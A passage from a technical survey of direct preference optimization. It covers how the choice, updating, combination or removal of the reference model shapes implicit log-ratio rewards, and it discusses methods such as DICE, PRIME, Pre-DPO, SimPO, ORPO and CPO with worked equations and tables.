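DICE always scores against the model from which the current policy was trained. In the first round that is the SFT model, and in the second it is the initial DPO model. The change of reference affects what the second-round scores contain. Writing π₋₁ for the SFT model, π₀ for the initial DPO model and π₁ for the policy after one round,

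β log(π₁/π₋₁) = β log(π₁/π₀) + β log(π₀/π₋₁)

Second-round scores contain only the first term on the right, so they omit the direct effect of the original preference training, which is in the second term. Those preferences still influence π₁ through the first round's rankings and the replayed pairs, but the score no longer measures everything the policy has learned since the SFT model.

DICE can't supply information about people's preferences that the original training missed. If the DPO model wrongly learned that confident answers are better, it will rank confident answers first and train itself to produce more of them. The researchers warn that a poorly trained implicit reward can make the procedure collapse, and they did not see continuous improvement beyond three rounds.

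### Scoring the steps of a solution

For mathematical problems, a program can check the final answer, but it is harder to tell which step of a failed solution went wrong. Process reward models score each step, but training them requires step labels, which are expensive to collect from humans and take a lot of computation to produce automatically. Math-Shepherd, an automatic method, labels a step by sampling several continuations from it and checking how many reach the correct answer. With 10 steps and 8 continuations per step, one solution requires 80 further samples.

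Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this cost. They train a log-ratio on whole solutions, knowing only whether each final answer is correct, and then score individual steps by adding up the log-ratios of their tokens. They justify this by proving that the log-ratio of an unfinished solution, summed over its tokens so far, equals

β log(average of exp(r(y)/β) over completions drawn from the reference)

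where r(y) is the log-ratio score of the completed solution. This quantity lies between the average and the maximum score of the reference's completions. It moves towards the average as β grows and towards the maximum as β shrinks, if the scores of the completions stay the same. The difference between its values before and after a step is the step's reward.

The identity follows from the policy's probabilities summing to one, so it holds for any two language models that give the same texts nonzero probability, including untrained ones. It relates the score of an unfinished solution to the model's own scores for the completions, not to their correctness. If the model scores complete solutions badly, the step scores will be wrong too. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* raises the related objection that training fits the log-ratio of the whole sequence to the correctness of the answer, but the model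 then has to score partial sequences, which training never fitted directly.

The researchers trained on 33,000 mathematical problems, each with eight solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The same model was the starting point and the reference, with β at 0.05. To test the scorers, the researchers generated up to 64 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark and selected the one with the highest score, where a solution's score was that of its worst step. Averaged over three generating models and three numbers of candidates, the selected solution was correct for 50.4% of problems with the DPO version, compared with 47.8% for the researchers' own implementation of Math-Shepherd and 49.1% for the best existing reward models they tested. Math-Shepherd also needed at least 40 times as much computation for data collection and training as the DPO version, and about 39 times as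 much as a version trained with a cross-entropy loss. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the DPO version's training did not improve the results, though the labels were noisy.

The cross-entropy version needs no pairs and treats σ(r(y)) as the predicted probability that a solution is correct. The partition function doesn't cancel in this version, so the reference limits the predictions. If the reference solves a problem with probability p, the average score of its correct solutions can't exceed β log(1/p), because the average of exp(r/β) over all its solutions is 1. At β = 0.05 and p = 0.5, this limit is 0.035, a predicted probability of only 51%, so the output isn't a calibrated probability of correctness. The scorer can still rank solutions well by giving incorrect ones much lower scores, and this version averaged 48.4%.

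A good scorer was not necessarily good at solving problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 45.2% of the test problems when it answered directly. After DPO training, it was the best scorer but solved only 25.8%, possibly because the comparisons raised the probability of correct solutions relative to incorrect ones while probability moved to text that nobody had judged. The trained model was useful mainly as a scorer, so its implicit reward was not a by-product of a useful policy.

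Running two models to score a response also takes time. When a 7-billion-parameter model generated the solutions, generation and scoring together took 50% longer than with an ordinary process reward model. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, the difference was only 10%, because generation took most of the time.

### Removing the reference from training and scoring

To see whether they could avoid running the reference model, Yuan and colleagues trained one scorer with it and one without it, then tested each scorer both with and without the reference. Without the reference, a step's score depends only on its log-probability under the trained model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when each scorer was used to choose among 64 solutions.

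| Training | Scoring | Mistral 7B solutions | Llama 3.1 8B solutions | Llama 3.1 70B solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reference | With reference | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 |
| With reference | Without reference | 27.8 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| Without reference | With reference | 28.4 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| Without reference | Without reference | 25.6 | 58.2 | 74.0 |
| No training (the reference model itself) | Without reference | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 |

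Dropping the reference at scoring time slightly lowered results on Mistral's solutions and slightly raised them on the two Llama models' solutions. One percentage point is only five problems, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The largest difference is a drop from 28.4 to 25.6 for the scorer trained without a reference. The benefit of training is much clearer, at least for the two weaker generators.

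The researchers attribute this to the reference already being good at evaluating solutions. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on preferences, and choosing solutions by its probabilities alone worked fairly well, as the last row shows. If both models give a good step a high probability, dividing by the reference's probability removes part of the evidence that the step is good. The researchers consider this a disadvantage when choosing among finished solutions, but useful in reinforcement learning, because small rewards for steps that the reference already takes prevent overtraining on them.

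They limit their conclusion to scorers built from strong models that have been through preference training. Their theoretical argument also has a gap. They point out that the identity still holds with a uniform reference, and say that the reference's constant log-probability cancels when one compares responses. But a reference that gives every next token the same probability gives longer responses lower probabilities, so its contribution cancels only between responses with the same number of tokens. Dropping the reference therefore changes how the scorer treats length, though the change did little harm in this experiment.

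### Step rewards during reinforcement learning

PRIME, the successor to this method, uses the token scores to train a policy. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) initialize the policy, the scorer and the reference from the same SFT model. In each round, the policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers. The scorer and the reference are used to compute a log-ratio reward for every token. The scorer then trains on the new solutions with the cross-entropy loss, and the policy trains on the token rewards combined with the checked results. The reference stays frozen throughout.

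Updating the scorer helps it stay accurate as the policy's solutions change, and Cui and colleagues report that this was essential. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRIME improved performance on difficult mathematical problems by 6.9% over reinforcement learning that rewarded only final results, and reached the same level with 2.5 times fewer samples. Unlike DICE, PRIME can also use checked answers to correct the scorer. If the scorer favours a persuasive but wrong solution, the next round of training labels that solution as wrong.

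Reward errors at individual steps can still harm training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the problem for process rewards in general. The usual training procedure adds up the rewards of all later steps, so their errors also accumulate, and a policy can learn to produce steps that receive high rewards by mistake. A successor method called PURE combines the rewards differently to reduce this effect.

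*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions and observations. It trains the scorer with a DPO-style loss on pairs of attempts at the same task. According to the paper, PRIME works only when each attempt either succeeds or fails. The scorer's reference model is the previous version of the policy rather than a frozen SFT model, so an action's score shows how the scorer rates it relative to the agent's recent behaviour. Once the agent routinely takes a good action, that action can no longer receive a large score.

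Scoring steps with log-ratios also restricts how researchers format the text. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) compares several process reward models, most of which output scores at blank lines inserted between steps. The researchers left these markers out for the implicit model because extra tokens would change the probabilities its rewards depend on. They also used the same chat format for the trained model and its reference, which was the original model without fine-tuning.

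## The case for choosing or updating the reference

Using the SFT model as the reference is a convention. The derivation of DPO holds for any fixed model that gives every response nonzero probability, so some researchers tune the reference, as they do β, to get a better policy. Changing the reference also changes the trained model's implicit reward.

The reference affects training only through its log-odds of the preferred response against the rejected one. *sDPO* (Kim, Kim et al., 2024) describes these log-odds as a lower bound, because the loss pushes the policy's log-odds above them. On this view, a reference that already favours the preferred responses raises the bound. However, the loss does not enforce this bound, so a policy can finish training below the reference's log-odds on some pairs and have a higher loss there.

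### Using a stronger model as the reference

Liu and colleagues tested stronger references on two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They trained both with DPO on UltraFeedback, using one of three references: the SFT model itself, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, or Llama 3 70B Instruct. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores at the best β for each combination.

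| Reference | Reference's own score | Mistral 7B after DPO | Tulu 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SFT model itself | 7.57 (Mistral), 8.50 (Tulu 2) | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

With the Mistral reference, the Mistral model gained 4 points, but Tulu 2 scored lower than it had before DPO and degenerated when β was 0.1 or lower. Llama 3 was by far the strongest reference, but using it made little difference to either model.

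Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained. The two Mistral models come from the same base model, and Tulu 2 comes from the predecessor of Llama 3. They inferred compatibility from the results rather than measuring it. Llama 3 70B has ten times as many parameters as Tulu 2 and a different tokenizer, so a shared family name is weak evidence that the two models assign similar probabilities. Liu and colleagues say the field needs better tools for measuring similarity because estimates of the KL divergence vary too much.

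The Llama 3 results may be noise. They differ from ordinary DPO by 0.9 points for Mistral and 0.7 for Tulu 2, and *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9 points for its trained models on the same benchmark. That leaves two clear effects, one good and one bad, both with the same Mistral reference.

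The good result may come largely from imitating the reference. With the Mistral reference, the Mistral model did best at β = 1 and still scored 18.74 at β = 10. At β = 10, a reward gap of 3 requires the policy's log-odds to exceed the reference's by only 0.3, so the optimal policy is almost a copy of the reference. The best trained model also scored no higher than the reference.

Kim and colleagues found that a reference model's earlier preference training mattered more than its size. They trained two Mistral-based models on UltraFeedback with different references and averaged each model's scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The two models averaged 70.13 and 69.72 with a 7-billion-parameter reference that had already been through DPO, 68.87 and 68.41 with the usual SFT reference, and 67.86 and 68.90 with a 70-billion-parameter reference.

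### The implicit reward before training

In ordinary DPO, the reference is the starting model π₀, so every implicit reward starts at zero. If the reference is a different model, each response starts with an implicit reward of β log(π₀/π_ref). Small per-token differences in log probability add up, so at β = 1 the reward for a long response can easily start 20 above or below zero.

The weights on the pairs are then unequal from the first step. Suppose β is 1. If the reference's log-odds for the preferred response are 20 higher than the starting model's, the pair has nearly the full weight of 1. If they are 20 lower, its weight is about two billionths, and the pair has almost no effect on training. An incompatible reference could therefore do harm by concentrating training on an arbitrary part of the data.

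In the ideal case the starting model leaves no trace. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β) wherever training began, and its score against π_ref is the true reward minus a prompt offset. Scoring the same policy against its SFT model gives something else:

β log(π/π₀) = r(x,y) + β log(π_ref(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − β log Z(x)

This score includes a bonus for every response that is more probable under the stronger model than under the SFT model. In practice, training also stops well short of the ideal. Responses whose probabilities it barely changes keep roughly their initial scores against π_ref, which come from comparing two existing models and contain no information from the preference pairs.

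If the two models have different tokenizers, as Tulu 2 and Llama 3 do, one can still compare the probabilities they give to a whole response. But the score can no longer be divided among tokens, because the models split the text differently.

### Updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues start with the SFT model as the reference and update the reference from the policy during training. Their "hard" update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. Their "soft" update replaces the reference's parameters after every step with a weighted average of the policy's parameters (weight α) and the old reference's (weight 1 − α).

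Updating the reference model during training is meant to counteract DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of both responses in a pair, which moves probability to text outside the dataset. Once the policy separates a pair well, the weight on that pair approaches zero and the loss becomes flat, which may make the decline hard to reverse. Copying the policy into the reference resets the log-ratios to zero and restores the gradient. In 100 runs of a small artificial problem, ordinary DPO gave probability to sequences outside the data, and updating the reference reduced this.

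On a Llama 3 8B model that Gorbatovski and colleagues had fine-tuned, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 18.2 with DPO to 27.3 with soft updates to the reference model and 27.7 with hard updates. On Meta's own instruction-tuned version, it rose from 40.3 to 43.5 with soft updates and 42.8 with hard ones. The DPO scores come from the SimPO paper, whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues reproduced, so some of the difference could come from details of training. Their own comparisons on smaller tasks were less consistent. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, soft updates lost to DPO more often than they won on both dialogue and summarization.

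Iterative DPO uses hard updates on a larger scale. It runs DPO in stages, often with newly generated pairs, and each stage takes the previous stage's policy as its reference. DICE, described above, works this way. Suppose that stage k optimizes a reward r_k exactly, always with the same β. By the derivation of DPO, with Z_k as that stage's partition function,

β log(π_k/π_k₋₁) = r_k − β log Z_k

Adding up these equations for K stages cancels every intermediate policy:

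β log(π_K/π₀) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K − β (log Z₁ + … + log Z_K)

The score of the final policy against the first model is therefore the sum of all the stage rewards, up to an offset that depends only on the prompt. The score against the last reference, π_K₋₁, includes only the last stage's reward, r_K. In the following example with β = 1, the first stage's reward is for accuracy and the second's is for politeness.

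| Response | r₁ | r₂ | π₀ | π₁ | π₂ | Score of π₂ against π₀ | Score of π₂ against π₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.538 | 0.657 | −0.063 | 0.201 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.209 | 0.155 | 0.437 | −0.299 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.188 | −0.063 | −0.299 |

B scores highest against the first model, as it should for the two rewards together, but A scores highest against the last reference, where the difference in accuracy between B and C disappears. If β changes between stages, scoring with the final β multiplies each r_k by the ratio of the final β to that stage's β, so the stages no longer count equally.

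Often every stage uses the same kind of judgment, so each r_k is the same reward r. The judgments don't depend on what the policy has already learned, so every stage adds r again, and the final policy is proportional to π₀ exp(K·r/β). One DPO run with β divided by K would have the same optimum. In the ideal case, updating the reference only weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the SFT model. Gorbatovski and colleagues nevertheless report that lowering β is not enough to match their results. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated the versions with updated references higher than DPO models with the same KL divergence from the SFT model. If this holds more widely, the benefit comes from the path that training takes, since the optimum is the same.

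With frequent updates, the last reference is almost useless for scoring. Gorbatovski and colleagues updated the reference every 32 steps (τ = 32) when training the Llama models, so a score against the last reference reflects at most 32 steps of training. With their soft updates (α = 0.8), the reference would trail the policy by only a quarter of a step after each update if every step moved the parameters equally far, and nearly all the scores would be close to zero.

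*sDPO* trains the model in two stages, first on about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca and then on about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. Starting from an 11-billion-parameter SFT model, this method averaged 74.31 on the four multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 72.67 for DPO on all the data at once. Kim and colleagues put the easier dataset first. When they divided the data at random instead, the two-stage method still updated the reference but scored 72.56, no better than DPO. The gain therefore seems to depend on the order of the data.

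### Restarting from the SFT model with a trained reference

In the staged methods, the previous policy is both the new reference and the new starting point. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) separate the two roles in *Pre-DPO*. They first train the SFT model with DPO or SimPO. Then they return to the original SFT model and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the model from the first run as the reference, which they call a guiding reference.

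Pan and colleagues describe the reference as a "data weight adjuster". At the start of the second run, a pair's weight depends on how far the first run shifted the log-odds towards the preferred response. With β at 0.05, a shift of 30 towards that response gives the pair a weight of 0.82, and a shift of 30 away from it gives 0.18. In ordinary DPO, both pairs would start at 0.5. They argue that this weighting directs training to pairs the model can learn and away from those that conflict with the rest of the data.

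The SFT model's implicit reward, measured against the guiding reference, is the guide's own implicit reward with the sign reversed, apart from scale. Every pair that the first run learned to rank correctly is therefore ranked incorrectly at the start of the second run, and training has to make up the whole difference before the implicit reward favours the preferred response.

The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores before and after the second run.

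| | Llama 3.2 3B Base | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Base | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10.5 | 36.3 | 24.8 | 52.2 |
| Second run with the DPO model as reference | 12.5 | 39.3 | 27.4 | 53.3 |
| SimPO | 13.1 | 33.8 | 34.7 | 51.7 |
| Second run with the SimPO model as reference | 18.1 | 35.0 | 37.2 | 54.6 |

The score rose in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, at least for the two Llama models, which scored only 11.0 and 35.2 after two epochs of ordinary DPO. Liu and colleagues had already tried the same method on their Mistral model with less success. Their DPO-trained reference scored 16.24, and the second run scored 16.75 at the best of five values of β and below the reference at the other four.

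A change in the optimal policy can hardly explain the gains either. If both runs learned the same reward r exactly, the final policy would be proportional to π_SFT exp(r/β₁ + r/β₂). For Llama 3.2 3B Base, Pan and colleagues used β₁ = 0.005 and β₂ = 0.05, which is equivalent to a single run with β ≈ 0.0045. This is so close to the first run's 0.005 that the improvement must come from how the weights affect training. In this ideal case, the final model's score, computed with β₂, is r against the guide and 11r against the SFT model, so both give the same ranking. Real runs learn slightly different rewards, and then the score against the SFT model mostly reflects the first run.

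Researchers disagree about whether to use a reference already trained on the same preference pairs. Kim and colleagues measured the average log-odds that their references gave to the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, which were −38.6 for the SFT model, −25.1 after the first stage, and 84.4 for a model trained on those same pairs. They attribute the last figure to overfitting and warn against adopting published models whose training data might overlap with one's own. Pan and colleagues recommend a reference trained on the same pairs. They split UltraFeedback into halves and trained a guiding reference, or guide, on each. Policies trained on the first half scored 13.9 with the guide from that half, 12.9 with the other guide, and 11.6 with ordinary DPO. On the second half, the corresponding scores were 14.1, 13.8 and 13.9, so neither guide made much difference. Kim and colleagues did not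 train a model against their overfitted reference, so their warning remains a conjecture.

### Several references at once

Someone who can't decide between references could average the log-ratio scores against all of them. For K references with weights α_k that sum to one,

Σ_k α_k β log(π/π_k) = β log(π/π̄) − β log C(x)

where π̄(y|x) = π₁(y|x)^α₁ · … · π_K(y|x)^α_K / C(x)

and C(x) is the sum that makes π̄ a probability distribution. The average is thus an ordinary log-ratio score against one reference, the weighted geometric mean of the originals, plus a prompt offset that cancels within each pair. Training on averaged log-ratios is ordinary DPO with π̄ as the reference, and one can read the resulting scores in the usual way.

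Averaging the losses from several references is not equivalent to using a single reference. Suppose that β is 1, the weights are equal, and two references give a pair log-odds of 0 and 4. If people prefer y_w half the time, the combined loss is lowest when the policy's log-odds are 2, as it would be with one reference at the mean of 2. If they prefer it 95% of the time, the combined loss is lowest at 6.22, and a single reference would need log-odds of 3.28 to give the same result. Because the required reference depends on the strength of the preference, no fixed reference reproduces the combined loss, and the trained model has no log-ratio score that equals its Bradley–Terry reward.

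*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) compares both approaches. For the single combined reference, it uses an existing method, MRPO, which starts from a weighted sum of KL penalties. The exact solution to that problem uses the geometric mean of the references, but MRPO maximizes a lower bound on the objective, which leads to a harmonic mean. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the model that gives the lowest probability. If two equally weighted references give a response probabilities of 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻⁶⁰, the geometric mean before rescaling is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the harmonic mean is 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰.

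The policy in their experiments was a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the seven references had 0.5 to 14 billion. They measured how often the trained policy gave the preferred response the higher length-normalized probability. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgments, six of the seven references, each used alone in ordinary DPO, beat every method that used all seven. On UltraFeedback, only one combined method did better than the single references, by a margin close to the noise, and several others crashed. Averaging the losses generally worked better than merging the references.

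Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of a single reference matters little, because the model learns mostly from the preference pairs and the reference serves mainly as a check on grammatical coherence. This is hard to reconcile with the 12-point difference between the two models that Liu and colleagues trained against the Mistral reference. But Wu and Echarghaoui trained a very small model for one epoch on 5,000 pairs and did not judge any generated text, so they would have missed the degeneration that Liu and colleagues saw.

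### Log-ratios between two models as a reward for a third

A log-ratio can also serve as a reward for a model that appears in neither half of it. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) takes a 3-billion-parameter model before and after DPO and uses the difference to train a model of 7 or 8 billion. The small pair generates text by choosing tokens with high values of

log π_after(a|s) − (1 − α) log π_before(a|s)

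At α = 1 this is ordinary generation from the DPO model, and at α = 0 it is the token's implicit reward without the factor β. The method excludes tokens to which the DPO model assigns low probability. An explicit reward model gave the responses high scores for α up to 0.5 and much lower scores above that, so subtracting the reference's log-probability improved the text.

The larger model first learns to imitate these responses through fine-tuning. DPO then trains it with the small pair's responses as preferred, its own as rejected, and the fine-tuned model as the reference. Its final implicit reward therefore reflects an assumption that the small pair's responses are better, which no judge checked for each comparison. The reward also leaves out whatever the larger model learned from imitation, because the reference had already learned it.

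Work on distillation has since made the choice of reference explicit. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities on them by minimizing KL(π ‖ π_T). Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning beyond Teacher* that this is the RLHF objective with β = 1 and the teacher's log-ratio, log(π_T/π_ref), as the reward. The reference cancels, as in the earlier proof that any policy is optimal for its own log-ratio score, so π_ref can be any model. They then multiply the reward by a factor λ, which makes the optimal student proportional to π_T^λ · π_ref^(1−λ), so the reference matters unless λ is 1. Suppose there are two possible answers, the teacher gives the first a probability of 60%, and λ is 1.5. The student then gives that answer a probability of 74% if the reference gives it 30%, but only 48% if the reference gives it 80%.

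With λ above 1, a student trained on several specialist teachers outperformed all of them on mathematics and coding. The teachers were versions of the student's own starting model after reinforcement learning, so that model was the natural reference. When the teacher is larger than the student, the reference can be either the student's starting model or the teacher before reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues report better results with the teacher's earlier version, though it takes more compute to run and may not be available. This is plausible because the log-ratio then contains only what reinforcement learning changed, whereas with the student's starting model it also includes every difference between a large and a small model.

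*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the teacher as the reference and adds a separate reward, so a student that copies the teacher has an implicit reward of zero. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses one model for the reward's denominator and another for the KL penalty. The reward is the log-ratio of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after reinforcement learning to the same model before it, while the penalty keeps the 8-billion-parameter student close to its own starting point. At the optimum, the student's log-ratio to its starting point is proportional to the smaller model's log-ratio, up to an offset, so the student's implicit reward is the one derived from the smaller model.

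The log-ratio between the teacher and the reference is an informative reward only on text that the two models might plausibly write. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the reference gives it 10⁻⁸, the log-ratio is 6.9, ten times the reward for a token that the teacher raised from 30% to 60%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a student with too weak a KL penalty can drift toward implausible text, where the log-ratio is large but no longer reliably indicates improvement. Too strong a penalty keeps the student from following the teacher at all, and the best strength varied between pairs of models.

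## The case for dropping the reference, and what SimPO and ORPO score instead

Choosing or updating a reference still leaves a second model in the training loss, but the policy generates responses without it. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) therefore argue in *SimPO* that the trained score should be the policy's own likelihood. A response can have a high log-ratio only because the reference gave it a very low probability, and the policy may still hardly ever produce it. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the policy gave the rejected response a higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs whose log-ratios were correctly ordered.

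DPO's derivation allows for such disagreements, as the earlier example with three responses showed, so the objection is to DPO's goal, a compromise between the reward and the reference. Someone who wants the model to produce the best response more often than any other doesn't need that compromise, as long as something else keeps the text coherent.

Dropping the reference also saves computation and memory. For a Llama 3 8B model, Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less run time and 10% less GPU memory than with an ordinary implementation of DPO. They add that DPO could use as little memory if the reference were run separately from the optimization. The saving lasts longer for anyone who later uses the model as a scorer, because they need only that model and don't have to find out which reference its developers used.

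### SimPO's score and loss

For a response of |y| tokens, SimPO's score is

(β/|y|) log π(y|x)

This is the average log-probability of the response's tokens, multiplied by β. The loss for a preference pair is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Dividing by length corrects for the number of tokens, and β sets the scale, as in DPO. Meng and colleagues used a β of 2.0 or 2.5 in their main SimPO experiments, but tried values from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO. Most of the difference comes from dividing by length. For a 200-token response, a β of 2 multiplies the total log-probability by 2/200, or 0.01.

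The target margin γ is a positive constant that sets how far the preferred response's score should exceed the rejected one's. For a Llama 3 base model, Meng and colleagues set β to 2 and γ to 1. The score gap then reaches γ when the responses' average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.5, so the tokens of the preferred response are typically 1.65 times as probable as those of the rejected one. At that gap the loss is still 0.69, the same as the DPO loss when the two scores are equal, and it keeps falling as the gap widens.

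In the gradient, a pair has the weight

β · σ(score of y_l − score of y_w + γ)

With γ at 1, the σ factor in SimPO's gradient is 0.73 when the two responses have equal scores, compared with 0.5 without a margin. SimPO also divides each token's gradient by the length of its response. DPO weights every token equally, so a long response can dominate the update.

This loss does not penalize the policy for moving away from the SFT model it starts from. To keep it close, Meng and colleagues rely on small learning rates, varied training data and the tendency of large models to retain what they have learned. They report that the policy stayed reasonably close to the SFT model, but acknowledge that it could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

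The SFT model still affects the score, because training starts from its probabilities. SimPO's score splits into two parts:

(β/|y|) log π(y|x) = (β/|y|) log π_SFT(y|x) + (β/|y|) log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x))

The second part is a length-normalized DPO score. SimPO adds the average log-probability under the SFT model to this score, so responses that the SFT model was likely to generate get a higher reward. This helps if the SFT model's probabilities indicate quality, as they did when Yuan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to choose among mathematical solutions. But it also lowers the reward for good answers with unusual phrasing.

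The argument from generation supports using the policy alone more strongly than it supports averaging over tokens. Sampling depends on a response's total probability π(y|x), not on its average per token. Beam search and multiple-choice tests often use the average to compare finished candidates. But Meng and colleagues evaluated SimPO by sampling responses for AlpacaEval 2 and taking the most probable token at each step for Arena-Hard. Neither procedure computes an average over the response, so length normalization needs a separate justification.

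### ORPO's log-odds and CPO's summed log-probabilities

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, drop the separate SFT stage along with the reference. They were responding to a side effect of supervised fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on preferred responses only, the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose too. ORPO therefore adds a penalty for the rejected response to the supervised loss:

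−log P(y_w|x) − λ log σ( log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x) )

where log P(y|x) = (1/|y|) log π(y|x) and odds(y|x) = P(y|x)/(1 − P(y|x))

P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it already corrects for length. *RainbowPO* (2024), which sets several preference-training methods side by side, therefore describes ORPO as using a form of length regularization. The first term is the supervised loss, and λ weights the comparison. Hong and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models.

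"ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model" interprets odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to generate the response than not to generate it. That would be correct if P were the probability of the response, but P is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. For a 200-token response with a geometric mean of 0.6, the odds in the loss are 1.5, while the model's probability of generating that response is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

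Log-odds rise whenever P rises, so ORPO's score and the average log-probability always rank responses in the same order. They differ in the size of the gaps:

| Average token probabilities of two responses | Difference in log-probability | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

When the model is nearly certain of both responses, the log-odds still separate them clearly. The same effect appears in the gradient of the log-odds, which is the gradient of log P multiplied by 1/(1 − P). This factor is 1.25 at P = 0.2 and 100 at P = 0.99. The factor in Hong and colleagues' formula is therefore largest at high likelihoods, although they write that it amplifies the gradient at low ones.

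ORPO's supervised term makes it harder to interpret the log-odds as a reward, because it raises the probability of y_w no matter how far y_w is already ahead of y_l. The score gap that minimizes the combined loss is therefore not generally the one that matches people's choices, which would minimize the Bradley–Terry loss alone.

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, had already removed the reference for machine translation. Their method, CPO, compares summed log-probabilities and adds a supervised loss:

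−log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x)) − log π(y_w|x)

Xu and colleagues obtain the first term by replacing the reference with a uniform distribution, so that its two probabilities cancel. They also prove that this term is an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant, if the DPO reference is an ideal policy that exactly matches the distribution of preferred translations. This bound doesn't show that the two losses have the same minimum. The lack of length normalization probably matters less in translation than in open-ended dialogue, because competing translations of a sentence tend to have similar lengths.

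### The plain score and the entropy bonus

CPO's comparison uses the simplest score without a reference, β log π(y|x). Liu and colleagues prove that training on this plain score corresponds to a reward maximization problem of its own:

maximize the average of r(x,y) over responses drawn from π, plus β · H(π)

H(π) is the entropy, the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy always gives the same response and largest when all responses are equally probable. The objective rewards varied output, whereas RLHF penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference.

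Replacing π_ref(y|x) with 1 for every response turns the RLHF objective into this one, so DPO's derivation carries over. The optimal policy is

π*(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y exp(r(x,y)/β)

and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log π*(y|x) + β log Z(x)

The offset cancels within each pair, as it does in DPO. Liu and colleagues also show that every class of equivalent rewards contains a function of the form β log π(y|x), so a score without the reference model can represent the same preferences as DPO's log-ratio.

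Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, use the same derivation to give SimPO a theoretical foundation. But they stress that neither the division by length nor the margin γ follows from it, and call both empirical modifications. The derivation therefore covers CPO's comparison term but not SimPO's score.

An entropy bonus is a weak substitute for a reference because it treats all text alike. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, almost all of them gibberish. Suppose one response is good and all the others have the same lower reward. The good response's reward must then be higher by about 1,037β, or 104 at β = 0.1, for the optimal policy to give it even half of the probability. A reference model makes such a gap unnecessary because it already gives gibberish almost no probability. Preference pairs usually contain two fluent responses,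 so they provide little information about how bad gibberish is. In practice the policy stays fluent because it starts from a fluent model and training stops early.

Çağatan and Akgün tested the entropy bonus in reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new responses throughout training. They used Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summarization task and divided the entropy term by length. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat its SFT starting point at any of the six bonus strengths tested. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at a low learning rate, but it improved about as much without the bonus. They ran each setting only once. They explain that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus rewards a response more as its probability shrinks. SimPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so these results don't apply to it directly,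 but they give no reason to credit the entropy bonus for SimPO's stability.

### Two kinds of uniform reference

People often describe the plain score as DPO with a uniform reference. "Uniform" can mean two things here, with opposite effects on length.

If the reference assigns the same constant to every response, the constant cancels when two responses are compared, so it makes no difference whether it is 1 or smaller. The score is then β log π(y|x), which falls with each added token. Xu and colleagues call this constant reference a uniform prior. It is a probability distribution only if response length has an upper limit, because probability can't be spread evenly over infinitely many responses.

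A reference can also give every token in the vocabulary the same probability at each step. With V tokens, a response of |y| tokens then has the reference probability V^(−|y|), and the score is

β log π(y|x) + β |y| log V

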